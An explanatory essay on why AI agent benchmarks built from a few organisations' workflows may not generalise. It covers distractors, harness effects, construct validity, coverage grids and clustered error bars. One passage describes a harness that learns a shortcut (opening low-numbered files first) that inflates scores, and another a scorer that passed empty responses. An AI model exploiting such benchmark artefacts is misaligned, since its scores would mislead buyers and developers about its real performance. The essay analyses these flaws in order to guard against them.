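# Benchmarks built from a few organisations' workflows: why scores may not generalise, and how to guard against tuning to distractors

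## How a workflow benchmark is built, and what distractors do in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems on the same work. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are systems that use a language model to search files, operate software and take many steps toward a goal. A workflow benchmark takes its tasks from organisations' working procedures, such as how a shop handles a disputed charge or how a clinic obtains consent before an operation. Buyers use the scores to choose products, and developers use them to decide what to fix next. Many of these benchmarks draw on one organisation or a handful, and their builders add irrelevant or misleading material, called distractors, to make the tasks harder. Both practices limit what people can conclude from a score about how a system would perform at organisations outside the test.

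### The parts of a benchmark

An organisation here is the source that a group of tasks has in common. It may be a company, one customer's account in a shared software product (a tenant), a codebase, or a firm that the benchmark's builders made up. Its workflows are the sequences of steps by which it gets work done, and a task is one scored item. If the task is to settle a customer's complaint about a duplicate charge, an AI system, like an employee, needs the billing policy and that customer's records. The documents, records or tools that a task requires are its evidence. The builders place distractors alongside the evidence, which look relevant but either do not help or point to a wrong answer.

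The protocol is how all this material reaches the system, including file names and formats, the order of search results, and the wording of a tool's output. Two benchmarks could present identical work through quite different protocols. The scorer, which can be a program, a person or a second language model, compares the system's result with a reference answer or a list of requirements.

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) describes how builders write the instruction, starting environment, reference solution and scoring program separately, and can end up with four slightly different versions of one task. It cites τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because the scoring program accepted empty responses.

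### The model and the harness

In a workflow benchmark, the model runs inside a harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, define the harness as everything around the model: its standing instructions, the tools it can call, how it receives tool output, and the rules for trimming a conversation that gets too long. A developer can therefore change a score by changing the harness but not the model.

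How much it changes is less clear. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the PI harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI, so the choice of harness decided which model looked better.

Liu and Han's results are a reason to be cautious about such gaps. They tested seven models in three harnesses on software repairs, then reran combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with no change. No harness led consistently, but some pairings showed large effects. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of their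 gap may be noise, but noise alone is very unlikely to move the difference between two models by 38 points.

Tuning means using benchmark results to guide changes to a model or harness, whether a person or a program makes them. It is ordinary engineering and usually well meant.

### Building DRFLOW step by step

*DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to generate its benchmark, so readers can follow closely how it was built. The system being tested reads a collection of company and personal files and writes a workflow, which is the list of steps that one particular person should take. One healthcare task concerns informed consent from a patient who speaks little English.

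The work starts with a task seed. A language model, GPT-5.2, invents a question, a company and a user with a role there, then uses these to write a general company policy and a description of the user's situation. In the second stage, Khondaker and colleagues instruct the model to turn the policy into a generic workflow of 12 to 15 steps, of which 6 to 8 depend on a condition, such as whether a clinic should book a video or telephone interpreter.

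The model then writes the company's files. It hides each step of the workflow in a realistic business document, where one subsection contains the step and the others contain filler. It also writes company distractors, which are procedures that the same firm could plausibly have but that don't help answer the question.

In the fourth stage, the model combines the generic workflow with the facts about the user and picks the branch that applies at each condition. Human annotators check this personalised workflow, which then serves as the reference answer. In the fifth stage, the facts that determine each branch (for example, that a patient prefers Spanish and has asked for an interpreter) go into emails, chat messages and personal documents, along with user distractors about unrelated events at work.

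Half of the tasks stop there. For the other half, the "mixed" split, the model invents two further questions from the same line of work and writes 24 files about them. For the consent task, one question could be how to get consent for an incapacitated patient through a legal representative. The information in these files can all be accurate, but the system has to recognise that it belongs to a different case.

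DRFLOW has 100 tasks in five domains (business-to-business sales, consumer services, education, healthcare and law), with 1,246 reference steps and more than 3,900 sources. These totals somewhat overstate how much distinct material it contains, because the 50 mixed tasks repeat the questions of the 50 original ones. Each original task has 12 to 21 pieces of evidence and 7 to 13 distractors, and the per-task counts add up to roughly 2,600 different sources. Three annotators reviewed the 50 questions for realism. They agreed on 33 in the first review, and the other 17 were revised and reviewed again.

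### What the extra files did to the scores

The main score in DRFLOW is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the system's steps that match some step of the reference workflow. Recall is the share of reference steps that the system found. A second language model, GPT-4o, judges the matches, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reference workflow has 12 steps, a system that writes 16 steps, 8 of them correct, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 57%. A system that writes 40 steps, including all 12 correct ones, has perfect recall, but its precision is 30% and its F1 only 46%. F1 is thus lowered by extra steps as well as missing ones. DRFLOW calculates F1 for each task and then averages, so its average F1 cannot be calculated exactly from its average precision and recall. On ten tasks, human F1 scores and those of GPT-4o correlated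 at 0.883.

Khondaker and colleagues also built an agent for the benchmark, DRFA, and ran it with four models. Its average F1 was 57.93 on the original tasks and 43.91 on the mixed ones. Precision fell from 52.31 to 37.95 and recall from 69.30 to 58.70. The agent still recovered much of the general procedure, but it filled in details from the wrong case. In the task about a duplicate charge, the first step in one output was to log another customer's dispute about the price of a mid-cycle upgrade, and that step was properly cited. A separate measure, which covers only whether the cited files support each step, fell much less, from 87.84 to 82.89.

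The experiment doesn't show whether the new files hurt performance because of their resemblance or just their number. Adding 24 files to an average of about 28 nearly doubles the total, and no version adds 24 unrelated files for comparison. The citations suggest that resemblance mattered. In a sample of 20 mixed tasks, DRFA rarely cited ordinary distractors, which received 2.2% of its citations. Files from the similar cases received 27.2%, although there were only about twice as many of them.

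Later models score higher. Five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 68.06 with DRFA on a subset of 15 tasks. The five did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Scores depended heavily on the harness. With GPT-5.2 in every case, F1 on the original tasks was 12.16 for a basic agent that reads every document and writes an answer directly, 54.17 for an agent adapted from an earlier benchmark, and 63.90 for DRFA. DRFA was also mildly tuned. Khondaker and colleagues compared scores with limits of 5, 10 and 15 rounds of research and chose 10, partly to save money.

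DRFA first reconstructs a generic workflow and then searches for personal facts to choose between its branches, the same order in which the benchmark's builders generated the tasks. Its planning prompt sets a target of 8 to 15 steps, and the generated policies have 12 to 15. This design may simply be a sensible way to work through office procedures, or it may partly suit DRFLOW in particular. Scores on DRFLOW alone are not enough to determine which.

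### Why these benchmarks stay narrow

Companies rarely let outsiders publish their confidential contracts, customer records and internal email. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) gives this as its reason for generating a whole fictional company instead. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses five invented organisations, including a hotel chain, an insurer and a digital bank, in place of a private collection of source records. The invented data keep the links between records, so an order can still be traced to its customer and its payment.

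*Finch* (2025) is an exception, with 172 workflows from real files. Many of the files come from Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse, and others come from financial institutions. Real files keep the mess of real work, but they limit a benchmark builder to the companies whose files are available.

Expert time also limits how many firms a benchmark can cover. *TheAgentCompany* is a benchmark of 175 tasks set in one invented software firm. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) report that 20 people spent more than two months and about 3,000 hours building it, or about 17 hours per task. They wrote each task, imported or invented its data, programmed the scoring and tested the whole benchmark. *Finch* took over 700 hours of expert work. Adding a second firm, with its own systems and history, would take many more hours.

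Builders have found ways to make tasks more cheaply, but these methods do less to increase variety. Rana and Ivanov drew 29 workflow patterns from 40 hours with experts on purchasing and manufacturing software. Their program then varied quantities, prices, deadlines and other settings to produce 300 tasks, which still cover only those 29 kinds of work. Khondaker and colleagues put the model fees for generating all of DRFLOW at about $25 to $50, and every question has its own company details. But one model wrote them all from one set of prompts, so fifty invented companies may differ far less than fifty real ones would.

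The third limit is that someone must be able to check the answer. Xu and colleagues divide each task into scored checkpoints. A short program can verify most of these checkpoints, and they concede that this favours fairly straightforward tasks. Their benchmark does not include designing a system architecture or thinking up a new product. Rana and Ivanov leave out negotiation, persuasion in free text and tacit managerial judgment, since none of these shows up reliably in the final state of a database. The remaining tasks are real work, but only the well-defined part of it. This bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures.

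### Two ways to fail at a new company

A team might build a benchmark from the claims departments of three insurers. After months of tuning, a system might complete 80% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 50% of the tasks at a fourth insurer that installs it.

The work may differ between insurers. At the first three, one employee can approve a small payment. The fourth requires a second signature, but that rule is in a contract with another firm, which the system does not check. An experienced employee from one of the first three might well make the same mistake in their first week at the fourth.

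Or the work may be the same and the old test flawed. Its builders wrote the evidence files before the distractors, so the evidence always had the lower file numbers. During tuning, the harness acquired a rule to open low-numbered files first and ignore the rest. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it raises the score by using a pattern in the benchmark that is absent from the real work. At the fourth insurer, file numbers don't indicate which files hold the evidence, so the system opens the wrong documents, while the experienced employee would have no trouble.

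Such regularities are easy to introduce by accident. In DRFLOW, the prompts specify four to eight sentences for a paragraph of company evidence and four or five for a company distractor. If the model's output kept to these lengths, a seven-sentence paragraph would be a strong hint that it was evidence.

The fourth insurer sees the same 30-point drop from either failure, and both may contribute to it, but they need different tests. If the team adds ten more insurers to the benchmark, it will find out about second signatures. If it also writes the new distractors last, however, the shortcut will work on all ten and keep the score high. Renumbering the files at random would expose the shortcut within a day, but it wouldn't show how other insurers approve a payment.

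## Deciding which organisations and tasks the score should speak for

Suppose the team with the three insurers reports that its system completed 80% of the tasks. That figure is easy to justify as a description of those three firms, but whether it predicts results at other insurers depends on how the team chose the firms and the tasks. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the team means it as a description or a forecast. Builders should therefore write down which organisations and tasks the score is meant to cover before they collect any tasks, and buyers should write down which ones they need it to cover before they look at a leaderboard.

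### Writing the claim

A usable claim specifies whatever could plausibly change the result: the type of organisation, the kind of work, the software that holds the records, the language, and the rules that staff must follow. It should also identify the model and harness and define success. "The system can process insurance claims" specifies almost none of this. A testable version, with invented numbers, is "The system correctly settles at least 75% of household claims under £1,000, in English, at British insurers with more than 500 staff, where one employee may approve the payment alone." An insurer that requires a second signature can tell that this claim doesn't cover it.

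Each phrase also implies work for the builders. "British insurers with more than 500 staff" requires a list of such firms and a way of choosing from it. "Household claims under £1,000" requires a mix of tasks that resembles what arrives in a normal month. If only three insurers agree to take part, the team can limit the stated scope to those three or explain why it thinks they are typical. Setting the scope before seeing the results matters because it is easy to change afterwards. A team whose system did badly on water damage may then decide that water damage was out of scope.

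### Construct validity and the review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the extent to which the tasks support the claim based on the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into several kinds, three of which bear directly on workflow benchmarks. Content validity is whether the tasks include every important part of the ability, so an insurance-claims benchmark with no complaints may lack it. Ecological validity is how relevant the test is to real settings, so a benchmark with unnaturally tidy records may lack it. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later performance, and it is poor if a system scores 80% on the test but 50% at another insurer. Coverage, meaning which organisations and kinds of work the tasks come from, is the part that builders can plan in advance.

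Bean and colleagues examined how well existing benchmarks handle these matters. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

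Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many rival versions or no clear one. Sampling was weaker, with only 17.1% drawing any of their tasks at random from a defined set of possible tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the builders used only material that was easy to get (convenience sampling), and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

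These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each article, and when second reviewers read 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. It stops in 2024, before any of the workflow benchmarks compared below, so it describes the habits of the field they came from.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

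- Define the ability, including what the benchmark leaves out.
- Measure that ability and nothing else, for instance by checking whether a strict output format is costing points.
- Build a representative set of tasks.
- State the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination, which is the leaking of test material into a model's training data.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
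- Justify the claim to validity.

Each comes with a checklist, and they suggest that builders publish their answers in an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped.

The third recommendation is the hard one for workflow benchmarks. Bean and colleagues favour random sampling, or stratified sampling, where the builder divides the possible tasks into groups and draws from each. A workflow benchmark has to sample organisations and then tasks within each organisation, and sampling the tasks carefully doesn't make up for choosing the organisations carelessly. To show what can go wrong, they cite a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that reuses them can't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Workflows taken from a software company's tutorials could cause a similar problem, because tutorials are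 designed to teach a feature clearly.

They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, and find it generally valid for school arithmetic. They have reservations about readers extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Readers of a workflow benchmark could easily overgeneralise in the same way, from one firm's procedures to "enterprise work".

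### Tasks, functions, domains and organisations

A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover only one organisation. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks, built from requests that employees of one AI startup had made to an AI agent. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) also covers one organisation, with 42 tasks written about a single tenant's business software.

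Task counts can also hide repetition. *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with twelve others and notes how many templates, or basic task patterns, some of them use. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of sales and customer-service work, has 8,560 tasks from 19 templates, or about 450 per template. The comparison has columns for tasks, domains, tools and database tables, but not for organisations.

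*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) has 420 tasks in Chinese, all set in one invented company with 75 employees. The tasks cover seven functions, which are areas of responsibility inside a company, such as finance or procurement. Readers can compare an agent's work in finance with its work in procurement, but they can't learn how a second company's finance department would differ from the first.

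Benchmarks use "domain" to mean different things. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) lists nine domains for customer relationship management, the software in which firms keep customer records. Some are industries, such as retail and travel, and others are functions, such as sales and marketing. The eight domains of Malay and colleagues include a function, human resources, as well as two applications, email and calendar. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) groups its most specialised tasks by industry, and *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) groups computer tasks by profession. Nine domains in one benchmark therefore can't be compared with seven in another.

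*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 234 tasks in a free developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run IT support and other internal services. The copy contains mock data, so the benchmark represents one real software system but no real company.

| Benchmark | Made by | Tasks and grouping | Organisations behind the tasks | Limits the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
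| EnterpriseClawBench, Zhong and colleagues | Horizon Research, Frontis.AI | 852 tasks, 7 role classes | One AI startup with over 100 employees | One deployment may not represent all organisations; data unreleased |
| TILES, Sriram and colleagues | Tessera Labs | 42 tasks, 7 suites | One tenant | Results may not transfer to other tenants; one company built the benchmark, the rubrics and the system |
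| OfficePrism, Liu and colleagues | Alibaba, HKUST (Guangzhou) | 420 tasks, 7 functions | One synthetic company | Does not represent the range of organisations, languages, roles or processes |
| World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues | Skyfall AI | 234 tasks, 4 task types | One ServiceNow developer copy with mock data | A subset of workflows in a single enterprise system |
| CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues | Salesforce | 555 tasks, 9 domains | Synthetic records; workflows from 5 applications and 22 public recipes | No independent expert panel reviewed all tasks |
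| EnterpriseOps-Gym, Malay and colleagues | ServiceNow Research, Mila | 1,150 tasks, 8 domains | Synthetic databases, with tasks by contributors from one data vendor | No limitations section in the main text |
| SQBench, Sun | Shaqiu Community | 220 tasks, 60 of them in 4 industries | None identified; tasks abstract common work patterns | Not a representative sample of processes, occupations or deployments |
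| *OSWORLD 2.0* | XLANG Lab and collaborators | 108 tasks, 7 professional domains | None identified; 31 imitation websites | Firms rarely share production workflows, so public material leans towards tutorials |

None of the eight benchmarks drew its organisations from a defined population, so sampling alone cannot justify applying their results to companies in general. Most of the authors acknowledge this. The broader claim about "enterprise agents" usually appears in the abstract or comes from a reader quoting it.

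Tasks were also selected within the source. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from the startup's records and kept 852, or 16%. They dropped candidates that they could not reproduce or that did not stand on their own, and rewrote the rest as single requests. All the candidates were also jobs that somebody had already thought worth giving to an agent, so the score covers only part of this one company's work.

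Malay and colleagues ran draft tasks through leading models and discarded the trivial ones. The best model they tested completed 37.4% of the remaining tasks. This score is useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate the share of office work the model could do. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, about 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good candidate tasks but cost too much to do often.

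The mix of tasks matters too, because an overall average can hide how well a system does the tasks a buyer needs. In CRM-Agent-Bench, customer support supplies 125 of the 555 tasks and is the hardest domain, with a mean success rate of 56% across sixteen systems, compared with 77% for travel, the next hardest. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the best overall score, but it completed 63% of customer support tasks, while Muse Glimmer 30B, twelfth overall, completed 68%. That difference is only six tasks and may be due to chance. Still, a call centre should look at the customer support scores before the overall ranking.

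Sun's headline score gives the industry tasks a weight of only 20%. Kimi K3 leads with 60.5%, but it completed 26.7% of the industry tasks. A hospital would want to know how models did on the 15 healthcare tasks, which make up 5% of the headline score.

### Filling in a coverage grid

A grid shows these gaps before anyone quotes an average. The rows are types of organisation, the columns are kinds of work, and each cell gives the number of tasks and the number of separate organisations they come from. Here is an invented example for an expanded insurance benchmark.

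| | Pay a routine claim | Answer a complaint | Refer a suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large national insurer | 80 tasks, 3 firms | 40 tasks, 2 firms | 20 tasks, 1 firm |
| Small regional insurer | 30 tasks, 1 firm | none | none |
| Broker handling claims for insurers | none | 10 tasks, 1 firm | none |
| Insurer in another country | none | none | none |

Seven of the twelve cells in the grid are empty, even though the benchmark has 180 tasks from five firms and someone could truthfully call it "180 tasks across three areas of insurance work". The bottom row, for insurers abroad, is blank, so the benchmark can't support any claim about them, and their language and regulator may both differ. No broker supplied a routine payment task, so the benchmark also can't support the statement that the system pays claims correctly "across the insurance sector".

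The cell for complaints at small insurers is also empty. A team might reason that if the system pays claims about equally well at large and small firms, and answers complaints well at large ones, it should also answer complaints well at small ones. That could be right, but it assumes that a firm's size affects both kinds of work in the same way, and a small insurer might leave complaints to one experienced person with no written procedure. The team can publish the result as an estimate, not a measurement, if it states this assumption beside it.

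Some filled cells are nearly as restrictive. All 20 fraud tasks come from one firm, so they test that firm's procedure for referring fraud, and adding 200 more from the same firm would not change this. A lower score at the small insurer wouldn't show that small insurers are harder, because its other peculiarities could also explain the difference. The top row holds 140 of the 180 tasks, so it largely determines the overall average. The best-supported claim is about routine payments at large national insurers, and it rests on only three firms.

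TILES has an empty cell that changes how to read one of its results. Sriram and colleagues label each task by where its answer can be found: only in the customer's own systems, in public documentation, or in the prompt itself. They then measure how much accuracy improves when a model also receives passages from a collection of notes about that customer's systems. The improvement averages 28.9 percentage points over all tasks but only 7.5 for modelling manufacturing data. The notes help most on tasks whose answers exist only in the customer's systems, and the manufacturing suite has no such tasks, so its low average doesn't show that a company's private knowledge matters little in manufacturing. Sriram and colleagues point out this gap, which can't be seen from the seven averages alone.

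A benchmark can cover every category with only a few tasks in each. Sun's 60 industry tasks are split evenly across four industries and three kinds of work, with five tasks for each combination. The balance makes comparison easier, but Sun declines to draw general conclusions about industries from so few tasks per combination. The number of healthcare tasks, 15, also doesn't show how many hospitals or clinics those tasks resemble.

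### When a lesson might carry over

Builders can sometimes learn something general from a few organisations. Gupta and colleagues argue that their findings can transfer to other systems because hidden workflows, automatic processes that change records without notifying the agent, operate in much the same way in most settings. In one of their examples, an agent assigns a laptop or other asset to an employee and sees only that the assignment succeeded. Because the employee now has more than three assets, one workflow lowers their security clearance, and a second then takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance.

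On 50 long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 32% of cases, but in only 4% without breaking a constraint. When it could also see a log of every change to the database, the figures rose to 58% and 30%. The other three models also improved, but by less. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

It is reasonable to expect the mechanism to transfer to other organisations, since many kinds of business software use automatic rules that set off other rules, but this doesn't show that the scores will transfer too. The 4% depends on how many hidden workflows the system contains and how often ordinary work triggers them. Experts wrote the constraint tasks specifically to set off such chains, starting from ten templates, so the benchmark can't measure how common the problem is on a normal day.

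To support the claim about the mechanism, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on systems from several other vendors, preferably ones that real companies have customised and whose workflows were written by people who didn't work on the benchmark. If agents again break far fewer constraints when they can see the log, the finding generalises. Switching off the hidden workflows should also remove most of the difference. If it doesn't, the log may be helping for some other reason, such as giving the agent record numbers that it would otherwise get wrong.

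Malay and colleagues provide partial support. In a separate simulated environment, they found that models often failed to take the follow-up steps that company policy required after a record changed. This weakness is related, but their tasks required the agent to carry out the steps itself, whereas in World of Workflows the software carries them out unseen. ServiceNow researchers also led that study, so it does not provide fully independent evidence from a second vendor.

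Zhong and colleagues, however, found that marketing and finance tasks were harder than most, and after reading the tasks and the agents' logs they put this down partly to company-specific conventions. Those conventions would differ at another firm. The labels in TILES suggest a way to separate company-specific material from material that applies elsewhere. Its 17 public tasks concern standard facts about business software, mostly from the vendor SAP, and a benchmark builder could reuse many of them for any company that uses the same products. Its 14 private tasks depend on one customer's systems and on the quality of the notes about them. The notes added 64.3 points on these tasks, but a company with poorer notes should not expect the same gain.

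### When one company is enough

A company choosing a system for its own use may learn more from a few dozen tasks drawn from its own records than from a thousand from elsewhere, provided that the tasks match its work and the seller didn't write the scoring rules. On EnterpriseClawBench, which a startup built from its own work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses and 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Judging by the logs, Hermes often blocked the model's actions with approval checks or cut its work short before it had saved a file. The startup therefore has good reason to avoid using Sonnet 4.6 with Hermes. The tasks date from March to May 2026, so it would need new ones to see whether the result holds as its work changes.

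One company is also enough to show that a failure can happen. A single case of an agent silently breaking a security rule disproves the claim that it never does so. But a high score at one company doesn't rule out failure at another.

Once a team has used a task to diagnose and fix its agent, that task is no longer an independent test of the agent. Sriram and colleagues found that their agent scored far below simple search on three tasks, whichever model it used. Two of the tasks had no assigned section of the notes, so the agent searched a default section. Assigning the right one raised their scores from about 17% and 50% to at least 95%. On the third task, a broad finance document kept outranking the specific notes that held the answer. It acted as a distractor, although nobody had planted it. Moving the notes to a separate topic raised the score from about 6% to about 72%. Sriram and colleagues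 disclose that their published results for the agent include the reruns. The repairs were worth making for this customer, but they were also tuning, so the team would need tasks that played no part in the repair to find out whether the agent now searches better in general.

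## Calculating how uncertain a score from a few organisations is

Once builders have written down which organisations a score should cover, they can calculate how far it might be from the true average for those organisations. The usual calculation is based on the number of tasks. If the score is meant to cover organisations that weren't tested, the number of organisations tested usually matters more, and an interval that accounts for this can be several times wider.

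An invented benchmark has 60 tasks from each of three organisations. A system completes 72% of the tasks at the first, 60% at the second and 48% at the third, for an average of 60%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/180), or 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a team would report 60% ± 7 points.

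### Why tasks from one firm are not independent

The formula assumes that task results are independent. But tasks from one firm share its software, rules and record-keeping habits. If the third firm files its contracts badly, a system may fail twenty tasks for that one reason.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with a cat food trial. A manufacturer compares two recipes over 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening. Only seven cats take part, one for each day of the week. A test that treats the 56 meals as independent observations gives mild evidence for the second recipe (p = 0.09). But each cat has its own tastes, so 56 meals from seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals from 56 cats would be.

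### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective number

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike tasks from one firm are. Write the result of a task as the overall average, plus a deviation shared by all tasks at that firm, plus a remainder specific to the task. If the firm deviations have variance B and the remainders have variance W, two tasks from the same firm have covariance B, because the firm's deviation is all they share. Their correlation is therefore

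ICC = B / (B + W).

An ICC of 0 means the firm makes no difference to the results, while an ICC of 1 means every task at a firm has the same result, so the team would learn as much from one task at that firm as from 60.

The design effect follows from adding up variances. Let V = B + W be the variance of a single task result. The sum of m results from one firm contains m variances of size V and m(m − 1) covariances of size ICC × V. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the firm's average:

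(V/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be V/m. The part in brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which sharing a firm inflates that variance. Averaging over several independent firms with the same number of tasks each divides the expression by the number of firms and leaves the design effect unchanged. The effective number of tasks is the actual number divided by the design effect.

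For the three firms, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The firm scores differ from their average by +12, 0 and −12 points. Their standard deviation is 12 points and their variance 0.0144.
2. Some of that is luck, since each firm has only 60 tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result within a firm is p(1 − p), which averages 0.2304 over the three. Dividing by 60 gives 0.0038.
3. Real differences between firms account for the rest, B = 0.0144 − 0.0038 = 0.0106.
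4. The total variance of one task result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the ICC is 0.0106/0.24, or about 0.044.
5. The design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.044 = 3.6, and the effective number of tasks is 180/3.6 = 50.

Even an ICC as small as 0.044 matters here because each task has 59 others from the same firm. With only two tasks per firm, its effect would be negligible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a similar example from safety testing, where prompts come in families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and an ICC of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is only 29% of the actual number. It also warns that using an effective number in a formula for independent results gives only a first approximation.

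### The average and the fourth organisation

With 50 effective tasks, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points, and the interval is ±14 points. This interval is still too narrow because it treats the ICC as known, when the team estimated it from three numbers.

The simplest fix is to ignore the individual tasks and treat the three firm scores as the sample. Their standard deviation is 12 points, so the standard error of their average is 12/√3, again 6.9 points. A standard deviation estimated from so few scores is unreliable, so we use the larger multiplier from the t distribution, which for three firms (two degrees of freedom) is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval becomes 60% ± 30 points.

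That interval is for the average over all firms of this kind. A fourth firm considering buying the system wants to know its own score, which will differ from the average as the first three did. The standard error for its score on 60 tasks is 12 × √(1 + 1/3), or 13.9 points. The interval is therefore ±60 points, from 0% to 120%, which covers the whole scale.

A limit above 100% suggests that the method doesn't suit these data well. The team can redo the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. The average then lies between 30% and 85%, and the fourth firm's score between 11% and 95%. These ranges are still too wide to help a buyer much.

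### More organisations or more tasks

If the true ICC is 0.044, the builders can calculate in advance how precise the scores from other designs would be. The table gives typical 95% intervals, in percentage points either side of a 60% average. The last column gives the interval for one further firm's score on 60 tasks.

| Design | Design effect | Effective tasks | Average over all firms | One further firm |
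|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 firms × 60 tasks | 3.6 | 50 | ±30 | ±60 |
| 3 firms × 600 tasks | 27.4 | 66 | ±26 | ±58 |
| 6 firms × 30 tasks | 2.3 | 79 | ±14 | ±34 |
| 12 firms × 15 tasks | 1.6 | 111 | ±10 | ±28 |
| 30 firms × 6 tasks | 1.2 | 148 | ±8 | ±26 |

Spreading the original 180 tasks over twelve firms narrows the interval by twenty points, while writing ten times as many tasks for the same three firms narrows it by only four. Three firms can never supply more than 3/0.044, or about 68, effective tasks, however many the builders write. The interval in the last column narrows more slowly and stops at about ±24, because firms differ and no benchmark can remove that uncertainty for a single buyer by averaging.

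Adding a firm costs money. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the best number of tasks per firm, √((C/c) × (1 − ICC)/ICC), where C is the cost of adding a firm and c the cost of adding a task. TheAgentCompany took about 17 hours per task to build. If each new firm took another 100 hours to set up (an invented figure), the best number would be about 11 tasks per firm. Eleven firms with 11 tasks each would take about 3,160 hours and give an uncertainty of ±12, while three firms with 60 tasks each would take 3,360 hours and give ±30.

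### Fixed and random effects, from Clark to Miller

The original ±7, which comes from counting tasks, is correct if the team only wants to know how the system does at these three firms. In that case the firms are a fixed effect, meaning that a repeat of the study would use the same firms and only the tasks would vary. If the team wants to draw conclusions about other firms, the three are a random effect, meaning that they are a sample from a larger group and a repeat would draw different ones.

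*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) makes an even narrower claim. It holds the tasks constant too, and says that its interval reflects random variation "on this fixed benchmark". Such an interval shows how much the score would vary if someone reran the same tasks, but not how much it would differ on other tasks or at other firms.

The distinction became prominent in the study of language through a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Experimenters treated their participants as a sample of people, but they treated their words or sentences as if no others existed and still drew conclusions about language in general. As Barr and colleagues recount, Clark argued that words have idiosyncrasies just as participants do, and proposed test statistics that allow for both. Forster and Dickinson checked the tests by simulation in *More on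 the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, the tests that allowed for only one kind of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's remedy was too cautious when the words differed little.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended the complaint to psychology as a whole. Researchers routinely model differences between people as random effects, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though they mean to generalise over those too. He argues that a verbal conclusion and the statistics behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. A paper that draws conclusions about "enterprise agents" but computes its error bars from three companies' tasks does not meet this requirement.

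Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the correction to tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, he recommends clustered standard errors. The formula adds up the results' differences from the overall average within each group, squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sums are large and the error bar grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one (1.34 against 0.44), which implies a design effect of about nine.

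The formula relies on having many groups. Applied to the three firms, it gives a standard error of 5.7 points. With Miller's multiplier of 1.96, the interval is ±11 points, compared with ±30 from the t distribution. Miller's examples have between 250 and 1,045 groups, enough that the two methods would give nearly the same interval. A team that follows his recommendation with only three firms will report an interval that is far too narrow.

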